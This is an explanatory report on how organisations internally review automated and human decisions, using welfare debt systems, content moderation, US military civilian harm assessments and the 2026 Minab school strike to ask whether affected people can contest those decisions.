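# Internal review of automated decisions and accountability to the people affected

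## What internal review is, and what accountability to affected people requires

Government agencies, armies and companies use computer systems to help make many decisions about people, and they usually check those decisions themselves. For example, a caseworker confirms a benefit debt that a program calculated, or a moderator glances at a post that a filter flagged. The person who loses the money or the post takes no part in the check and may not know it happened. The stakes range from those of Robodebt, the Australian scheme that raised welfare debts by computer, to those of the strike that hit a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. What the checkers do and whom they answer to determine whether the people affected get anything they can see, question or overturn.

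An automated decision is a decision about people that a computer system makes, or that a person makes largely on a system's recommendation. The definition includes systems that only recommend because a recommendation can settle the matter in practice. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, also include any process that produces information on which a human then bases a decision, in whole or in part. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, applies its stricter rules only to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, so a loan refusal that a clerk confirms with a click may escape them. Cobbe and colleagues also treat the decision as one point in a process that runs from commissioning the system to the decision's effects and any later investigation. Faults often arise outside the model,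 for instance in the purpose someone chose for it or in a bad assumption about how staff would use it, and a reviewer who looks only at the output will miss them.

In an internal review, people who answer to the organisation that made a decision check it before or after it takes effect. Layered approval is internal review in successive steps, and at each step the reviewer must agree or can pass the case upward. For example, an analyst proposes a decision, a supervisor confirms it and a lawyer clears it. An affected person is anyone who bears the consequences of the decision, whether or not they deal with the organisation, such as a child whose parent's benefit stops or the neighbour of a house that a missile hits.

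### Why organisations check their own decisions

There is a good case for internal review. A colleague with the file already open can stop a wrong decision in minutes, before it harms anyone, while a court may take months. Colleagues also know the work. Grant and Keohane (2005) point out in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* that officials often hold power because of their superior expertise or judgment, and ought to use discretion in exercising it. A superior can also impose sanctions that few outsiders can match, such as removing an official from their post or cutting their pay.

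Confidentiality is another argument for internal review. Files on people contain medical histories and bank records, sometimes those of third parties, and military files may contain intelligence sources. An insider can read all of this without exposing it. But an organisation that simply prefers not to explain itself can make the same argument. Cobbe and colleagues list deliberate concealment for commercial reasons as one type of opacity, and they cite an Australian applicant who could not find out how an automated system calculated rental subsidies because the system was a third party's intellectual property. Publishing everything would not solve the problem. They also warn that too much material, or material in a form its readers cannot use, can obscure a process as effectively as silence.

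Extra layers of review help only to the extent that the reviewers judge independently. Suppose each of three reviewers misses one error in five. If they judge independently, fewer than one error in a hundred gets past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). If the later two defer to the first, one error in five still gets through, with the approval of all three. Grant and Keohane describe checks and balances as requiring the cooperation of actors with different institutional interests. Colleagues in one chain of command tend to share a budget, a deadline and a boss, so layered approval can resemble checks and balances but lack the differing interests they depend on.

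### Quasi-automation

In the extreme case, the reviewer contributes nothing. The technology-policy scholar Ben Wagner calls this *quasi-automation*, where a system is in effect fully automated and a human is included as a rubber stamp. His main examples in *Liable, but Not in Control* (2019) are border searches and content moderation.

At some borders, software combines airline passenger records with social media data and estimates how likely each traveller is to belong to some group of criminals. A police officer then decides whom to search. The officer is formally free to ignore the software, but Wagner argues that officers follow its leads in practice, partly because even a fruitless search provides useful data for testing the system. They also have little time. According to the EU border agency Frontex, border guards decide whether a traveller is legitimate in 12 seconds on average. Yet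 the officer is personally liable for a mistaken search, while the software's developers have no liability. Wagner's account is weakest in its claim that officers almost never depart from the recommendation, because this rests on conversations with insiders and not on a count.

According to reports Wagner collected, the moderators Facebook hired through outside contractors had a few seconds to review each item. An algorithm had already selected the items they would see, largely by the number of complaints. Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, adds that software also removes some posts immediately, without sending them to a moderator. Moderators cannot correct errors in how the software handles posts they never see.

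Wagner offers seven criteria for telling a real human check from a nominal one. A process is closer to quasi-automation when the human has little time, lacks the qualifications for the task, gets little support, and must adapt to the system more than the system adapts to them. Heavy personal liability is another sign, since it suggests the human is there to take the blame. The reviewer also needs access to all the relevant information and the authority to change the decision.

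He goes further on authority and asks that reviewers use it regularly. This is hard to apply because a reviewer who agrees with the machine 99 times in 100 may be approving decisions without examining them, or the machine may be right that often. An organisation could find out which by adding known errors to the review queue and counting how many its reviewers catch.

Because some GDPR safeguards cover only fully automated decisions, a company could try to avoid them by adding a human at the end of the process. The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint advisory body of Europe's data protection authorities, anticipated this. Its guidance required oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, and ruled out a token gesture. Clyde doubts that human review can work at all, because an organisation with enough staff to review every decision properly would not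 need the automation. This goes too far, since reviewers do not have to remake every decision if they can check a sample, or if the people affected can tell them which cases went wrong.

### What accountability consists of

Even a diligent reviewer with ample time and authority may answer only to their manager. Whether that counts as accountability depends on the definition. Cobbe and colleagues build on one from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) by Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. He defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

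In Bovens's definition of accountability, the actor can be one official or a whole organisation. The forum is the person or body to which the actor must explain itself, such as a superior, a journalist, a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor must have a formal or informal obligation to give an account, so an actor that is free to choose what account to give, and when, does not meet the definition. The account must explain and justify the actor's conduct to a specific forum, which excludes propaganda and general information for the public. The forum must then be able to question whether the information is adequate and whether the conduct is legitimate, and to reach a verdict.

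Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the last part, consequences. Some think reporting, justification and debate are enough. Bovens thinks sanctions must also be possible, even if no one imposes them, because that possibility distinguishes accountability from a non-committal supply of information. He writes "consequences" rather than "sanctions" so as not to exclude ombudsmen, officials who investigate complaints against public bodies. In many countries ombudsmen cannot punish anyone, but they can be very effective at securing redress, and a parliament may apply the pressure that they cannot.

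Transparency alone is therefore not accountability. Publishing information can give a forum the material it needs, but it does not oblige anybody to read it, ask questions or pass judgment. Consultation is not accountability either, because it happens before the decision and accountability comes after. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* also places accountability basically after the event, but allows that a forum may watch the conduct as it unfolds and that policy-makers may act in anticipation of being held to account.

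Internal review can count as accountability, because a superior can be the forum to which an official answers. An office whose managers question caseworkers and discipline the careless ones therefore has real accountability, even though the people affected by its decisions have no part in it. Bovens proposes several standards for judging such arrangements, and they can give different results. A good internal review may do very well by his learning standard, which is whether officials get feedback that makes them reflect and improve. But his constitutional standard requires a forum visible and powerful enough to curb abuse of power, and a committee that no outsider has heard of will struggle to meet it.

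Layered approval adds what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, in which so many officials handle a decision that outsiders cannot tell who contributed what. A forum can avoid this problem by holding the whole organisation to account, or by starting with the person at the top. Judging each official by their own contribution is fairer, but it requires records of who did what, which an affected person rarely has.

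### Accountable to whom

Political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane treat the choice of forum, meaning who has the right to hold the powerful to account, as the central issue. They distinguish a delegation model, in which that right belongs to the people who entrusted the powerful with their power, from a participation model, in which it belongs to the people affected by their actions. The difference is seldom visible in a democracy, because voters both give the government its power and live under its decisions, but the two groups differ where there is no common electorate.

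The World Bank is Grant and Keohane's main example. Governments created it and fund it, the major financial powers control its executive board, and an inspection panel checks whether staff follow its policies. Its chief economist, Joseph Stiglitz, had to leave after he antagonised the US government. Under the delegation model, this accountability works well. The Bank also says it wants poor people to have more power over the public institutions that serve them, but the people affected by its loans have no comparable power over it. Critics who call the Bank unaccountable and officials who feel constantly supervised are therefore both right.

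The same pattern holds for companies and armies. Managers answer to shareholders, but Grant and Keohane see little reason to expect shareholders to object to conduct that profits the firm at outsiders' expense. A powerful democracy answers to its citizens, which guarantees foreigners nothing and can work against them if their interests conflict with the voters'. Adding internal reviewers does not change this. A review board that reports to the general, who reports to the minister, who reports to parliament, lengthens and perhaps strengthens the line of accountability to those who delegated the power, but it does not make anyone accountable to the family in the house.

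The group of "those affected" has no natural limit, which is a strong objection to giving them all a right to help make policy. Grant and Keohane themselves point out that if being affected gave a right to take part, everyone who buys petrol could claim a seat at the meetings of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel. The objection is much weaker against contestability, the practical ability of an affected person to challenge a decision and have it changed. A woman whose benefit an agency has stopped is easy to identify, and she is asking for a correct decision in her own case, not a vote on the welfare budget. The hard cases lie in between, where harm falls on bystanders not named in the decision or spreads thinly over millions of people.

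### Four questions

Put together, these arguments yield four questions to ask of any system of internal review.

1. Can affected people learn what was decided and why? Without this they have nothing to contest, and in Bovens's terms the account never reaches them.
2. Can they put their side to someone who must answer? A complaint form that nobody has a duty to reply to fails here, and so does a reviewer who cannot see the file.
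3. Does anyone outside the organisation decide? Bovens would accept a superior as the forum. Grant and Keohane's distinction shows why that may not be enough for people who never gave the superior any power.
4. Does a remedy or consequence follow? A remedy repairs the affected person's position, for instance by refunding the money, and a consequence falls on the organisation or its staff. Either can occur without the other.

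The questions should be answered with facts about how the process works in practice, not just what its rules say. A right of appeal that takes two years and requires a lawyer is a weak form of contestability for someone whose rent is due on Friday. The questions do not require every affected person to understand the software. Cobbe and colleagues object that explanations of models tend to leave the work of challenging decisions to the people subject to them, who often have little choice about being subject to them and care more about the purpose and outcome of the process than its mathematics. They propose that organisations keep records, from commissioning onward, that let a competent overseer reconstruct what happened. The question about outside decision-makers therefore deserves particular weight, because a regulator or a court can use such records even when the claimant cannot. Wagner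 argues that redress should go beyond blaming an individual and paying damages, and should change the procedure that caused the violation, since the same error will otherwise affect other people.

### Reading an overturn rate

Organisations that offer appeals often cite their overturn rate, the share of challenged decisions that a review reverses. This rate is easy to misread, as an example with invented numbers shows.

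Suppose an agency makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. Of the people with a wrong decision, 10% appeal, which makes 10 appeals. Of the other 900, 1% appeal, which makes 9. A perfect reviewer reverses the 10 wrong decisions appealed and upholds the 9 right ones, so the overturn rate is 10 out of 19, or 53%. The agency's error rate is 10%, and 90 of its 100 errors still stand, but someone who saw only the overturn rate might conclude that the agency gets half its decisions wrong or that the appeal system is vigorous.

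If a share *e* of decisions is wrong, a share *a* of the people with wrong decisions appeals, and a share *b* of the people with correct decisions appeals, then a perfect reviewer's overturn rate is *ea* / (*ea* + (1 − *e*)*b*). The appeals correct a share *a* of the errors. If *a* and *b* both rise fivefold, the overturn rate does not change, but the system corrects five times as many errors.

| Scenario (1,000 decisions, 100 wrong) | Appeals against wrong decisions | Appeals against right decisions | Reversals | Overturn rate | Errors corrected |
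|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few appeal, perfect reviewer | 10 | 9 | 10 | 53% | 10% |
| Many appeal, perfect reviewer | 50 | 45 | 50 | 53% | 50% |
| Few appeal, timid reviewer | 10 | 9 | 2 | 11% | 2% |

The timid reviewer, who misses eight of the ten errors that reach the desk, produces an overturn rate close to the agency's true error rate, which looks like a sign of a well-run office. Judging an appeal system also requires knowing how many people could have appealed and independently checking a sample of the decisions that nobody challenged. The appeal rate among people with wrong decisions depends on the first of the four questions, since nobody appeals against a decision they have not heard of.

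### Fair treatment and the feeling of it

The four questions concern what a procedure does. External legitimacy also depends on what people believe about the procedure. It covers both whether people outside an organisation accept its authority to decide and whether they have good reason to.

Procedural justice theory, the best-developed account of the belief, holds that people accept decisions more readily when they judge the procedure fair, even if they lose. It began in the 1970s with the psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker, who distinguished between a disputing party's control over the outcome and its control over the presentation of evidence and arguments. The psychologist Tom Tyler later shifted the emphasis from control to how people are treated. On his account, people look for voice (a chance to tell their side before the decision), neutrality (consistent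 rules, openly applied), respect for themselves and their rights, and signs that the decision-maker's motives are trustworthy. The theory predicts that people who find these will regard the authority as more legitimate and be more inclined to comply, meaning to follow the rules or cooperate with the authority afterwards.

Procedural justice theory predicts that people will respond badly to opaque internal review, because a person who never meets the reviewer has no voice and cannot observe whether the reviewer is neutral or well-motivated. But this is a hypothesis about how people react, and the evidence from policing, where reformers have relied on it most, gives reason for caution. *The limits of procedural justice* finds convincing evidence that perceived fairness and perceived legitimacy are associated, but little evidence that efforts to make policing fairer substantially improve cooperation.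 *Procedural justice and legal compliance* gives a somewhat more positive assessment of how such efforts affect citizens' views of the police.

MacCoun (2005) argues in *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, a review of the research, that the theory, if it is right, would be useful to honest and dishonest organisations alike. Dignity and a hearing are easy to provide, and an authority can use the appearance of them to distract people from unfair outcomes. He describes a settlement conference in a civil lawsuit where the lawyers had agreed on terms without their clients in the room. The plaintiff wanted her day in court, and her lawyer feared she would refuse the settlement. So the judge put on his robe, led her into an empty courtroom and sat her in the witness chair. She told her story and then accepted the terms the lawyers had already agreed on.

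She had voice and respect by Tyler's criteria but very little by the four questions, because what she told the judge could no longer affect the terms, though she could still refuse them. As MacCoun notes, Tyler himself has written that the psychological model does not address whether people ought to defer to legal authorities. The opposite mismatch can also occur, as when an appeal body corrects many errors through curt form letters but earns no trust for it. MacCoun suggests that researchers measure what people believe about a procedure separately from what it delivers, and then examine the gap.

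## How the US military reviews reports that its strikes harmed civilians

When someone reports that an American strike killed civilians, the military command responsible for the strike decides whether it did. The victims' relatives are usually foreigners who cannot vote in the United States. The current rules for these reviews are in *DoDI 3000.17* (2023), a Department of Defense instruction on how commands should limit civilian harm and respond to it. The rules cover all US military operations, so they apply whether or not software helped to choose the target. The department has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025.

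### From a report to a possible payment

A report of civilian harm can come from a pilot, an aid group, a news story, a social media post or a relative. Each combatant command, the headquarters that runs US operations in a region such as the Middle East, must give the public a way to submit reports, including one online. A civilian harm assessment cell, a small team at the command, collects the reports. It checks each one for the date, time and exact location of the incident, and for signs that people died or suffered harm and that US forces may have caused it. If any of this is missing, the cell should ask the sender for it where practicable.

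A relative can therefore start the process if they know it exists. Just Security's *Why the US Military Needs to Rethink How It Investigates Civilian Harm*, an article by researchers who studied these reviews, quotes Rahat Gul, an Afghan whose son died in a US strike on pine nut farmers in 2019. He said his family would not know where or how to file an official complaint. When several countries are bombing the same area, families may not know which one carried out the strike.

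The cell, or another unit the commander picks, starts with an initial review, comparing the report with other reports and with records of US operations around that time and place. If the reviewers find no operation that could have caused the harm, they can recommend closing the case. The relative cannot see those records. If the military logged a strike at the wrong coordinates, a valid case could be closed and nobody outside the military would be able to tell.

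If the case continues, the next step is a civilian harm assessment. Commands used to class reports as credible or non-credible. The 2023 instruction tells them to avoid both words and state whether it is "more likely than not" that US operations harmed civilians. As written, the test is fairly generous. A report passes, even without aerial imagery, if there is reason to believe that a US strike killed civilians and no stronger reason to believe that it did not. The new wording also matters to the person who sent the report, because "non-credible" sounds like a judgment of their honesty when the command may only have lacked information.

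The people who carry out a review or an assessment must be objective and must have had no direct part in the strike, but they can come from the same command. The commander or a delegate approves the result at each step, and nobody outside the military can approve or reject it. A commander who disagrees can return the work with guidance or give it to another unit.

A commander can also order a full investigation, for example if the assessment leaves questions unanswered or suggests misconduct. Investigators follow the rules of their own service, such as Army Regulation 15-6. Military criminal investigators handle suspected crimes. A finding that a strike killed civilians does not mean that anyone broke the law of war, which does not prohibit all civilian deaths. Relatives can ask for an investigation but cannot compel one, and even people inside the military can fail to get one. An Air Force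 lawyer flagged a strike at Baghuz, Syria, as a possible war crime, but this did not prompt an investigation at the time (Ramming Chappell 2024, *Towards Accountability*).

The instruction does not require commands to tell the family the outcome directly, but they must publish a report on their websites at least every quarter. The report must list each new incident with a tracking number, the cases still open, and the results of closed cases. It should briefly explain any negative result, for example by stating that the US did not conduct the strike or that the dead were not civilians.

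Relatives who disagree with a result have no right of appeal. They can send new information, and the command must reopen the case if it concludes that the information could change the outcome. This sometimes leads to a different finding. The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* for 2025 describes an air strike near El Burr, Somalia, in April 2018. Africa Command had already acknowledged that the strike killed a woman and a child. After civil society groups sent more information, the command re-examined the footage with new methods, interviewed more people and concluded in 2025 that the strike had also killed a teenage boy.

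The last step is the response, which can include an acknowledgement, condolences, medical care, repairs or an *ex gratia* payment (money the payer does not legally owe). The department describes these payments as expressions of sympathy, not admissions of wrongdoing or compensation for the loss. Commanders decide whether to offer anything, and the family has no enforceable claim even after the military has confirmed that it killed their relative.

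### How thoroughly the military investigated

The most systematic evidence on these reviews comes from *In Search of Answers*, a 2020 report by the Center for Civilians in Conflict, an advocacy group. Researchers from the group and Columbia Law School read 228 military investigations into incidents in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria between 2002 and 2015, and interviewed current and former officers, officials and human rights experts. The researchers report in Just Security that military investigators had interviewed civilian witnesses in 21.5% of the cases (about 49) and visited the site in 16% (about 36).

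In some of the other cases, the investigators found substitutes, such as asking witnesses to travel to another location or having local partners take photographs. But the files rarely explained why they had not done more, and commanding officers and legal reviewers accepted the conclusions anyway. Layered approval is weak when later reviewers defer to earlier ones. The lawyer and the commander could each have asked why nobody had spoken to the survivors, but apparently they seldom did.

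The sample ends before the recent reforms, so it has no evidence on how the 2023 rules work. It also contains only cases that reached an investigation, which leaves out reports that a command dismissed earlier and that probably received less scrutiny.

Reviews done from a distance can miss civilian casualties because aircraft see little of what happens inside buildings. The Intercept's *U.S. Military Rarely Visits Bomb Sites or Talks to Survivors* cites an unpublished Defense Department study of strikes in Afghanistan. In 90% of the cases it analysed, the first damage assessment from the air missed civilian casualties that ground forces later found. The figure covers only cases where ground forces found casualties, so it is not the error rate for all aerial assessments. Still, an aerial assessment that reports no civilian casualties is weak evidence that there were none.

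A strike in Mosul, Iraq, in March 2017 shows that a site visit can establish facts that a review of aerial footage alone cannot. An American aircraft dropped one bomb on two Islamic State snipers, and the building collapsed, killing more than 100 people. The military sent a team of 12, who investigated for several weeks. They found that dozens of civilians had been sheltering in the basement, which neither the Americans nor their Iraqi partners had known. According to the US military, the bomb had set off explosives that Islamic State had stored in the building.

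Journalists found similar problems across the wider campaign. Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal investigated nearly 150 coalition air strikes in Iraq for *The New York Times Magazine* in 2017, and found that one in five had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. In 2021 *The New York Times* combined an analysis of the Pentagon's own casualty files with reporting on the ground. It found repeated signs in the files of confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for what one already believes. This bias can also affect a review, because a reviewer who watches the same footage with the same assumptions as the person who approved the strike may well see the same thing.

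Families seldom learned the results of these investigations. The military might hold a public briefing after a very deadly strike, such as the one in Mosul, but those affected by smaller incidents often heard nothing. Payments were even rarer. According to The Nation's *The US Military’s Long History of Killing Innocents*, the Pentagon made one condolence payment in 2021 and none in 2020, even though the department says it has the authority and funds to pay whenever a commander considers it appropriate.

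### The 2022 action plan and its reversal

The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan*, released in August 2022, was meant to fix much of this. It listed 133 actions under 11 objectives, with a deadline of September 2025. Some were meant to prevent harm. For example, civilian environment teams would tell commanders where people lived and which services they relied on, and "red teams" would question whether a target was what it appeared to be. Other actions dealt with what happens after a strike, and included the assessment cells, a shared database of incidents and new guidance on responding to victims. A new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence would train staff, support the commands and collect lessons from past incidents.

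The plan promised that trained staff would read affected people's reports, and that records would be kept where they could be found when new evidence arrived. It proposed less change to who decides. The 2023 instruction, which put much of the plan into rules, left commanders to decide both the findings and the payments.

By October 2024 the department had filled nearly all of the 166 posts it had planned, according to the Center for Civilians in Conflict (2024). That year the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the department set performance goals to show whether the plan was working, but the department refused.

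The DoD Inspector General (2026), the department's internal watchdog, reviewed the plan in a report dated 13 May 2026. It found progress up to February 2025, by which time the department had issued its instruction, updated its doctrine, hired staff and set up the Center, and most commands had created assessment cells. The main text counts seven of the 11 objectives as mostly complete by then, though an appendix lists six. The label was generous, because an objective qualified if more than half of its actions were at least mostly complete, and an action could be "mostly complete" when most of the offices responsible were only on track to finish it.

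Some of the problems began before the change of administration in January 2025. Fourteen parts of the department reported trouble hiring qualified people. The steering committee in charge of the plan did not name the offices responsible for each action until December 2024 and had no reliable way to track progress. The database was supposedly on schedule for October 2025, but testers found it unusable.

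The work then largely stopped. In February 2025 the acting under secretary for policy and the Army secretary each proposed eliminating or sharply reducing the Center, and the Army also wanted to abolish the action plan and the instruction. In May the department asked Congress to repeal the law that requires the Center. By April 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had not announced a decision, but the Army had stopped funding the database, the steering committee had stopped meeting, and many of the specialist staff had left or moved to other jobs. The department completed none of the 11 objectives by the deadline. The inspector general concluded that the department might now be unable to comply with its own instruction, which federal law requires it to have.

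Management rejected the main recommendation, which was to make a plan for complying with the law. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, replied that the department already complied because it had appointed the senior official the law calls for and the Center still had full-time staff. The inspector general answered that the law also requires the official to oversee compliance with the policy and gives the Center specific tasks. Colby added that the policy should reflect the priorities of current leaders, and promised a review by the end of 2026. The Joint Staff, which supports the country's top military officer, defended the steering committee and maintained that it had checked the commands' progress, but the inspector general said the Joint Staff supplied no further evidence.

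The inspector general is a forum in Bovens's sense, but officials refused to let its staff observe a steering committee meeting or open the tool that tracked progress. When management rejected its recommendations, the inspector general could only list them as unresolved and ask again. Congress has more power, and has used some of it. According to Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report*, written by a member of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, lawmakers provided $11.6 million for 2026 after the Pentagon had cut its own request. The department had earlier estimated that it needed $72.8 million.

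The Center of Excellence shrank from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, according to an official report described in The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). Central Command, which covers the Middle East, cut its civilian harm team from ten people to one. When Airwars, a British group that monitors air strikes, tried to submit evidence of civilian deaths from the US attack on Venezuela in January 2026, Southern Command had no way to receive such reports. The Pentagon told Airwars to send the evidence to the Center instead.

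Congressional testimony in May 2026 indicated how much the remaining staff could review. A senator asked Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, whether the command had looked into public reports of nearly 40 strikes on hospitals and schools in Iran. He said it had not. Five days later, he told a House committee that he and his team had spent the weekend assessing the reports, and that only the one about a school in Minab matched an American strike. A weekend may be long enough to compare reports with strike records, but it leaves little time to look for witnesses.

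Rose and Allam (2026) report in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* that the backlash could lead to a partial reversal of the cuts. However, Allam and Rose (2026) report in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* that the US sent no delegation to a September meeting at NATO headquarters on protecting civilians, which was part of an effort the US had co-founded.

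### What the AI assistant does

While it was losing staff, the Center built a prototype AI assistant by adding its data on civilian harm to AskSage, an AI platform that the Army already used. The assistant helps military staff analyse the civilian environment during an operation, including where people live and where important infrastructure is. In one Army training exercise, it reportedly cut the time to produce civilian assessments by 97%. Several Army units have asked for access.

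The AI assistant's "assessment" is a picture of the civilians in an area, produced so that staff can take them into account. A civilian harm assessment judges whether a past strike killed anyone, and the Center's report does not describe the assistant as doing that. The 97% figure measures the assistant's speed in an exercise, not its accuracy. If the assistant is accurate, it could prevent deaths by giving commanders information they would otherwise have had no time to gather. But if its population data are out of date, it will produce wrong information faster, and the commands have lost many of the people who might have noticed the error.

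The Center also worked on a separate tool within Maven, the military's main AI-enabled software platform, to give commands more complete information about civilians. One defence official told The Intercept that the tool offered a better layer of protection. Neither tool gives survivors a new way to report a death or question a finding, and the department abandoned the database that might have helped them do so.

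### The casualty report for 2025

Each year the Department of War must report to Congress on the civilians its operations killed or injured. The report for 2025 was due on 1 May 2026, and the department submitted it on 10 August, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026). Most of the deaths the department acknowledges come from Operation Rough Rider, a campaign of strikes in the spring of 2025 against the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. The department counts 153 civilians killed and 243 injured in that campaign, all in three strikes. Another 15 incidents were still under assessment.

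Independent counts for the campaign are higher.

| Source of the count | Civilians killed | Civilians injured |
|---|---|---|
| Department of War | 153 | 243 |
| Mwatana for Human Rights, a Yemeni group | 208 | 341 |
| Airwars | at least 224 | not given |
| Yemen Data Project | at least 238 | 467 |

Mwatana's figures come from Common Dreams, Airwars' from the article on staff cuts, and the Yemen Data Project's from The Intercept's *Total Whitewash* (2026). The methods differ, and Middle East Eye's *'Unprecedented' civilian death toll in Yemen from US air strikes in 2025* explains that Airwars worked from hundreds of public claims of harm. Still, the official count is 64% to 74% of the outside counts. In the first two years of the campaign against Islamic State, the military acknowledged 152 civilian deaths, while Airwars estimated at least 1,500.

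For the two deadliest strikes in Yemen, there is almost no disagreement. The department counts 80 dead at the Ras Isa fuel port, and Airwars identified 84 by name, according to *Human Rights Watch Calls for War Crimes Probe Into US Bombing*. At a migrant detention centre in Saada, the department's table lists 68 dead, which is close to the number in Human Rights Watch's *Yemen* (2025), a statement issued soon after the strike. (The department's text gives 47 killed and 68 injured, but only the table's figures add up to the official total, so the text has probably swapped the two numbers.)

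These two strikes account for 148 of the 153 deaths the department accepts. If the outside groups also attribute about 150 deaths to them, those groups count some 60 to 90 deaths in the rest of the campaign, where the department has confirmed five. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from incidents the military has not yet assessed or has not looked at. Non-governmental organisations reported all 15 of the open cases.

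The process was slow and gave the people affected little. Nearly a year after the Saada strike, Central Command had released no assessment, according to Amnesty International (2026), although the rules call for quarterly public updates. The annual report came more than 15 months after the strike. It states that a payment was "not appropriate" in each of the three cases and gives no reason. Mwatana responded in *Reports of Pentagon Admitting Killing and Injuring Dozens of Civilians in Yemen* (2026) that victims have a right to redress and accountability. Even when the military has confirmed a death, the instruction gives the people affected no way to challenge a commander's refusal to pay.

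The total also depends on who counts as a civilian. Southern Command found no civilian casualties in 2025, although American strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific killed more than 120 people that year. The administration calls the dead "narcoterrorists", while The Intercept and the legal experts it cites regard them as civilians. Families who dispute that label have a harder task than those who dispute a casualty figure, because the military's classification has already excluded their relatives from the count.

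### Secrecy and the value of outside evidence

Commanders may withhold an incident from the public reports, or limit the details, if publication might reveal classified information, expose someone who spoke in confidence, damage an open investigation or invade someone's privacy. They may also withhold details that are harmless on their own, because an enemy that collects enough of them could learn how US forces operate. Another reason to hold back information is to avoid amplifying disinformation. That risk exists in Yemen, where a Houthi-run channel broadcast the early video from Saada.

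The military has good reasons to protect intelligence and witnesses, but they rarely justify hiding the result of a review. The 2025 report gives the date, place and death toll of each strike in Yemen and names the general types of evidence used, apparently without revealing any source. The exceptions are also broad, and the commander whose forces may have caused the harm decides when they apply. An outside body with security clearance could check those decisions without publishing anything secret.

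The department says it trusts its own assessments over outside reports mainly because it has flight plans, surveillance video and intelligence that outsiders lack, and because some outside groups rely heavily on news reports, which can be incomplete or wrong. Both points are fair. For instance, only the military's records can show whether an American aircraft was over a village at a given hour. But those records could not show who was in the basement in Mosul, and the near agreement on Ras Isa and Saada suggests that careful outside counts deserve more weight than the department's general warning implies.

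The two kinds of evidence work best together. For a ground operation in Al Baghdadi, Iraq, in January 2018, the military used intelligence, imagery, witness interviews and site visits, and has now acknowledged eight civilian deaths. In the three Yemen cases it interviewed no witnesses and visited no sites, because the area was contested. That is a convincing reason not to send an American team into Houthi territory, but a less convincing reason not to interview anyone, since Amnesty International obtained survivors' accounts of the Saada strike and two detailed written replies from the Houthi authorities.

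The study of 228 investigations recommended that investigators record why they had not interviewed witnesses or visited a site, so that others could judge the explanation. The 2025 report gives an explanation for Yemen, but repeats the same sentence for all three strikes.

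## The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city near the Strait of Hormuz. More than 150 people died, most of them children. The US military's checks before the strike did not stop it. By mid-October, the military had not published its investigation.

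The news agency AP (2026) reconstructed the morning of the strike from video, satellite images and interviews. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40, and staff at the school phoned parents to fetch their children. One father collected his ten-year-old son and offered a lift to two young relatives, who told him their own father was coming. He heard the explosions ten minutes after he left. According to Airwars (2026), a teacher who survived put the first impact at about 11:16 and the second less than a minute later. One missile hit the prayer room, where staff had gathered children for safety.

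The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. Munitions experts identified fragments in photographs from the site as parts of a Tomahawk cruise missile, and the US is the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks. According to most accounts, two missiles hit the school, but Iran's education ministry counted three.

Published death tolls also vary. The higher American figures come from OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) and a press release from Senator Adam Schiff's office, *Schiff Joins Slotkin, Gillibrand, & Colleagues to Press Pentagon to Release Findings* (2026).

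| Source | Date in 2026 | Killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media | early March | 168 | not consistent |
| OPB | 11 March | at least 165 | not given |
| Minab County prosecutor | 9 April | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Office of Senator Adam Schiff | 16 July | roughly 175 | around 120 |
| Airwars | 8 October | 157–168 | 123–125 |

The two most careful counts, by the prosecutor and Airwars, are nearly the same. The prosecutor lowered Iran's official toll after DNA tests, but Iran's footballers still wore pins with the number 168 when they arrived at the World Cup.

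### How a school passed as a military target

US military doctrine requires several checks before a planned strike on a fixed site. Analysts build a file on the target, and intelligence specialists vet it for accuracy. Staff then validate the target by checking that the strike would serve the commander's aims and comply with the law of war. They also consult the no-strike list, a register of protected places such as schools and hospitals. Planners choose a weapon and estimate the harm to nearby civilians, and a commander approves the target with advice from lawyers.

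Approval has several layers, but they all rely on the same file. A lawyer who reads in that file that a building belongs to a naval base has little reason to ask whether children are inside.

Officers at Central Command set the coordinates for the Minab strike using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), according to people briefed on the investigation who spoke to The New York Times. The school building had once been part of an adjoining base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images described by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) show that the school got separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016, and a play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. Reuters found a local business listing for the school and a website with many photographs of its pupils.

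A US intelligence analyst flagged the change in 2019, but the note never reached the people choosing targets, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder. An unnamed official gave AP a similar account. Three sources told CNN that the software used to develop targets repeatedly warned that old intelligence needed checking, and that staff ignored the warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

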